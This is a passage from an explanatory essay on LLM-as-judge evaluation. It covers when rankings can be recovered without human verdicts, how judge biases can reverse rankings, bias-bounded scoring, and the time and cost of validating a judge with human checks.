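Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when a judge can rank models without any human verdicts. If the judge only marks answers correct or incorrect, even a weak one can recover the true order, as long as its error rates are the same for every model and it accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The judge in the earlier example would give a score of 47% to a model that is right 40% of the time and 55% to one that is right 50% of the time, which understates the gap but keeps the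 order. If a judge's error rates differ only when it grades its own answers, two such judges and at least four models are enough to recover the order.

With three or more scoring levels, unlimited data may not settle the order. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for a poor answer, 2 for an acceptable one and 3 for an excellent one, and two models get the same average. The table shows two explanations that fit the judge's scores exactly:

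| | Model | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 |
| | B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Truth, if the judge marks a third of excellent answers as acceptable | A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |
| | B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 2.2 |
| Truth, if the judge marks a third of poor answers as acceptable | A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.9 |
| | B | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.8 |

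Model B is better under the first explanation and model A under the second. We can tell which explanation is right only from outside knowledge of how the judge tends to grade, such as a set of human verdicts. If the difference between two models is large, the same model may come out ahead under any plausible explanation, so the problem is worst when the models are close.

The assumption of equal error rates is also hard to meet, as the biology test showed. Dorner and colleagues describe a case where the judge reverses the ranking of two models. The judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and grades the models against its own answers. Both models get every question the judge gets right, plus some of the others, for true scores of 85% and 90%. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong and gives credit where a model shares its mistakes. The first model shares them on 15% of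 questions, so it scores 95%, while the second shares them on only 10% and scores 90%.

Removing a suspected bias is also risky without human verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length made it harder to identify the best summaries in a collection where human graders tended to prefer longer ones too.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a guarantee that needs no human verdicts. They make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measure how far the judge's scores move. They then pull the scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that such a change will rarely shift the results by more than a chosen amount. For four judges, the adjusted scores had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

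The guarantee covers only measurable biases on one fixed set of answers. It concerns stability, not accuracy, so the method can limit the influence of formatting but can't replace a comparison with human verdicts.

### The cost of a new domain

All of these corrections depend on people checking the judge on the kind of work it will grade. If a judge is 95% accurate, the number of random checks needed to confirm this to within 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence, is

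1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

Checking 456 items by hand takes 99 hours at 13 minutes each, the time measured for forecasting questions. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as long. An organisation with fewer than 456 items to judge would do better to have people judge them all. For the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved, the check would take about 30% of the time needed to resolve them all by hand. The saving becomes large only if later sets of items are similar enough to rely on the same check.

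Correcting a pass rate requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, not just its overall accuracy. If 29% of questions resolve Yes, as in that set, a random sample needs about 1,570 questions, or 340 hours of work, to include 456 with a Yes outcome. Checking a larger share of the questions that the judge resolved Yes would reduce this work, if the analysis accounts for the uneven sampling.

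Verdicts on expert work cost more. In the GDPval study, each comparison of professional work took over an hour, so 456 comparisons would take at least 456 hours, or 1,368 if three experts graded each one. Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At $500 an hour, 456 one-hour verdicts would cost $228,000.

Disagreement between experts raises the number of verdicts as well as the cost of each. The GDPval agreement rates implied that a typical expert sides with the majority about 82% of the time. If the majority view is the ground truth, a judge that is 95% accurate will agree with a single expert on only

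0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.788

of items. Working back from that figure to the judge's accuracy, to within 2 points, takes about 3,900 single verdicts instead of 456. Even this assumes that the experts' error rate is already known and that their errors are unrelated to the judge's.

More money can't shorten the wait when outcomes take years. Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved within three months, but a funder may need a decade to learn whether a research grant succeeded. By then, the company that hosts the judge will probably have replaced the model. The funder could test a current judge on old grants, but the model may have read about their results in training, so the test would overstate how well it will judge new ones. Testing the judge on early milestones avoids the wait, but shows only how well it verifies milestones.
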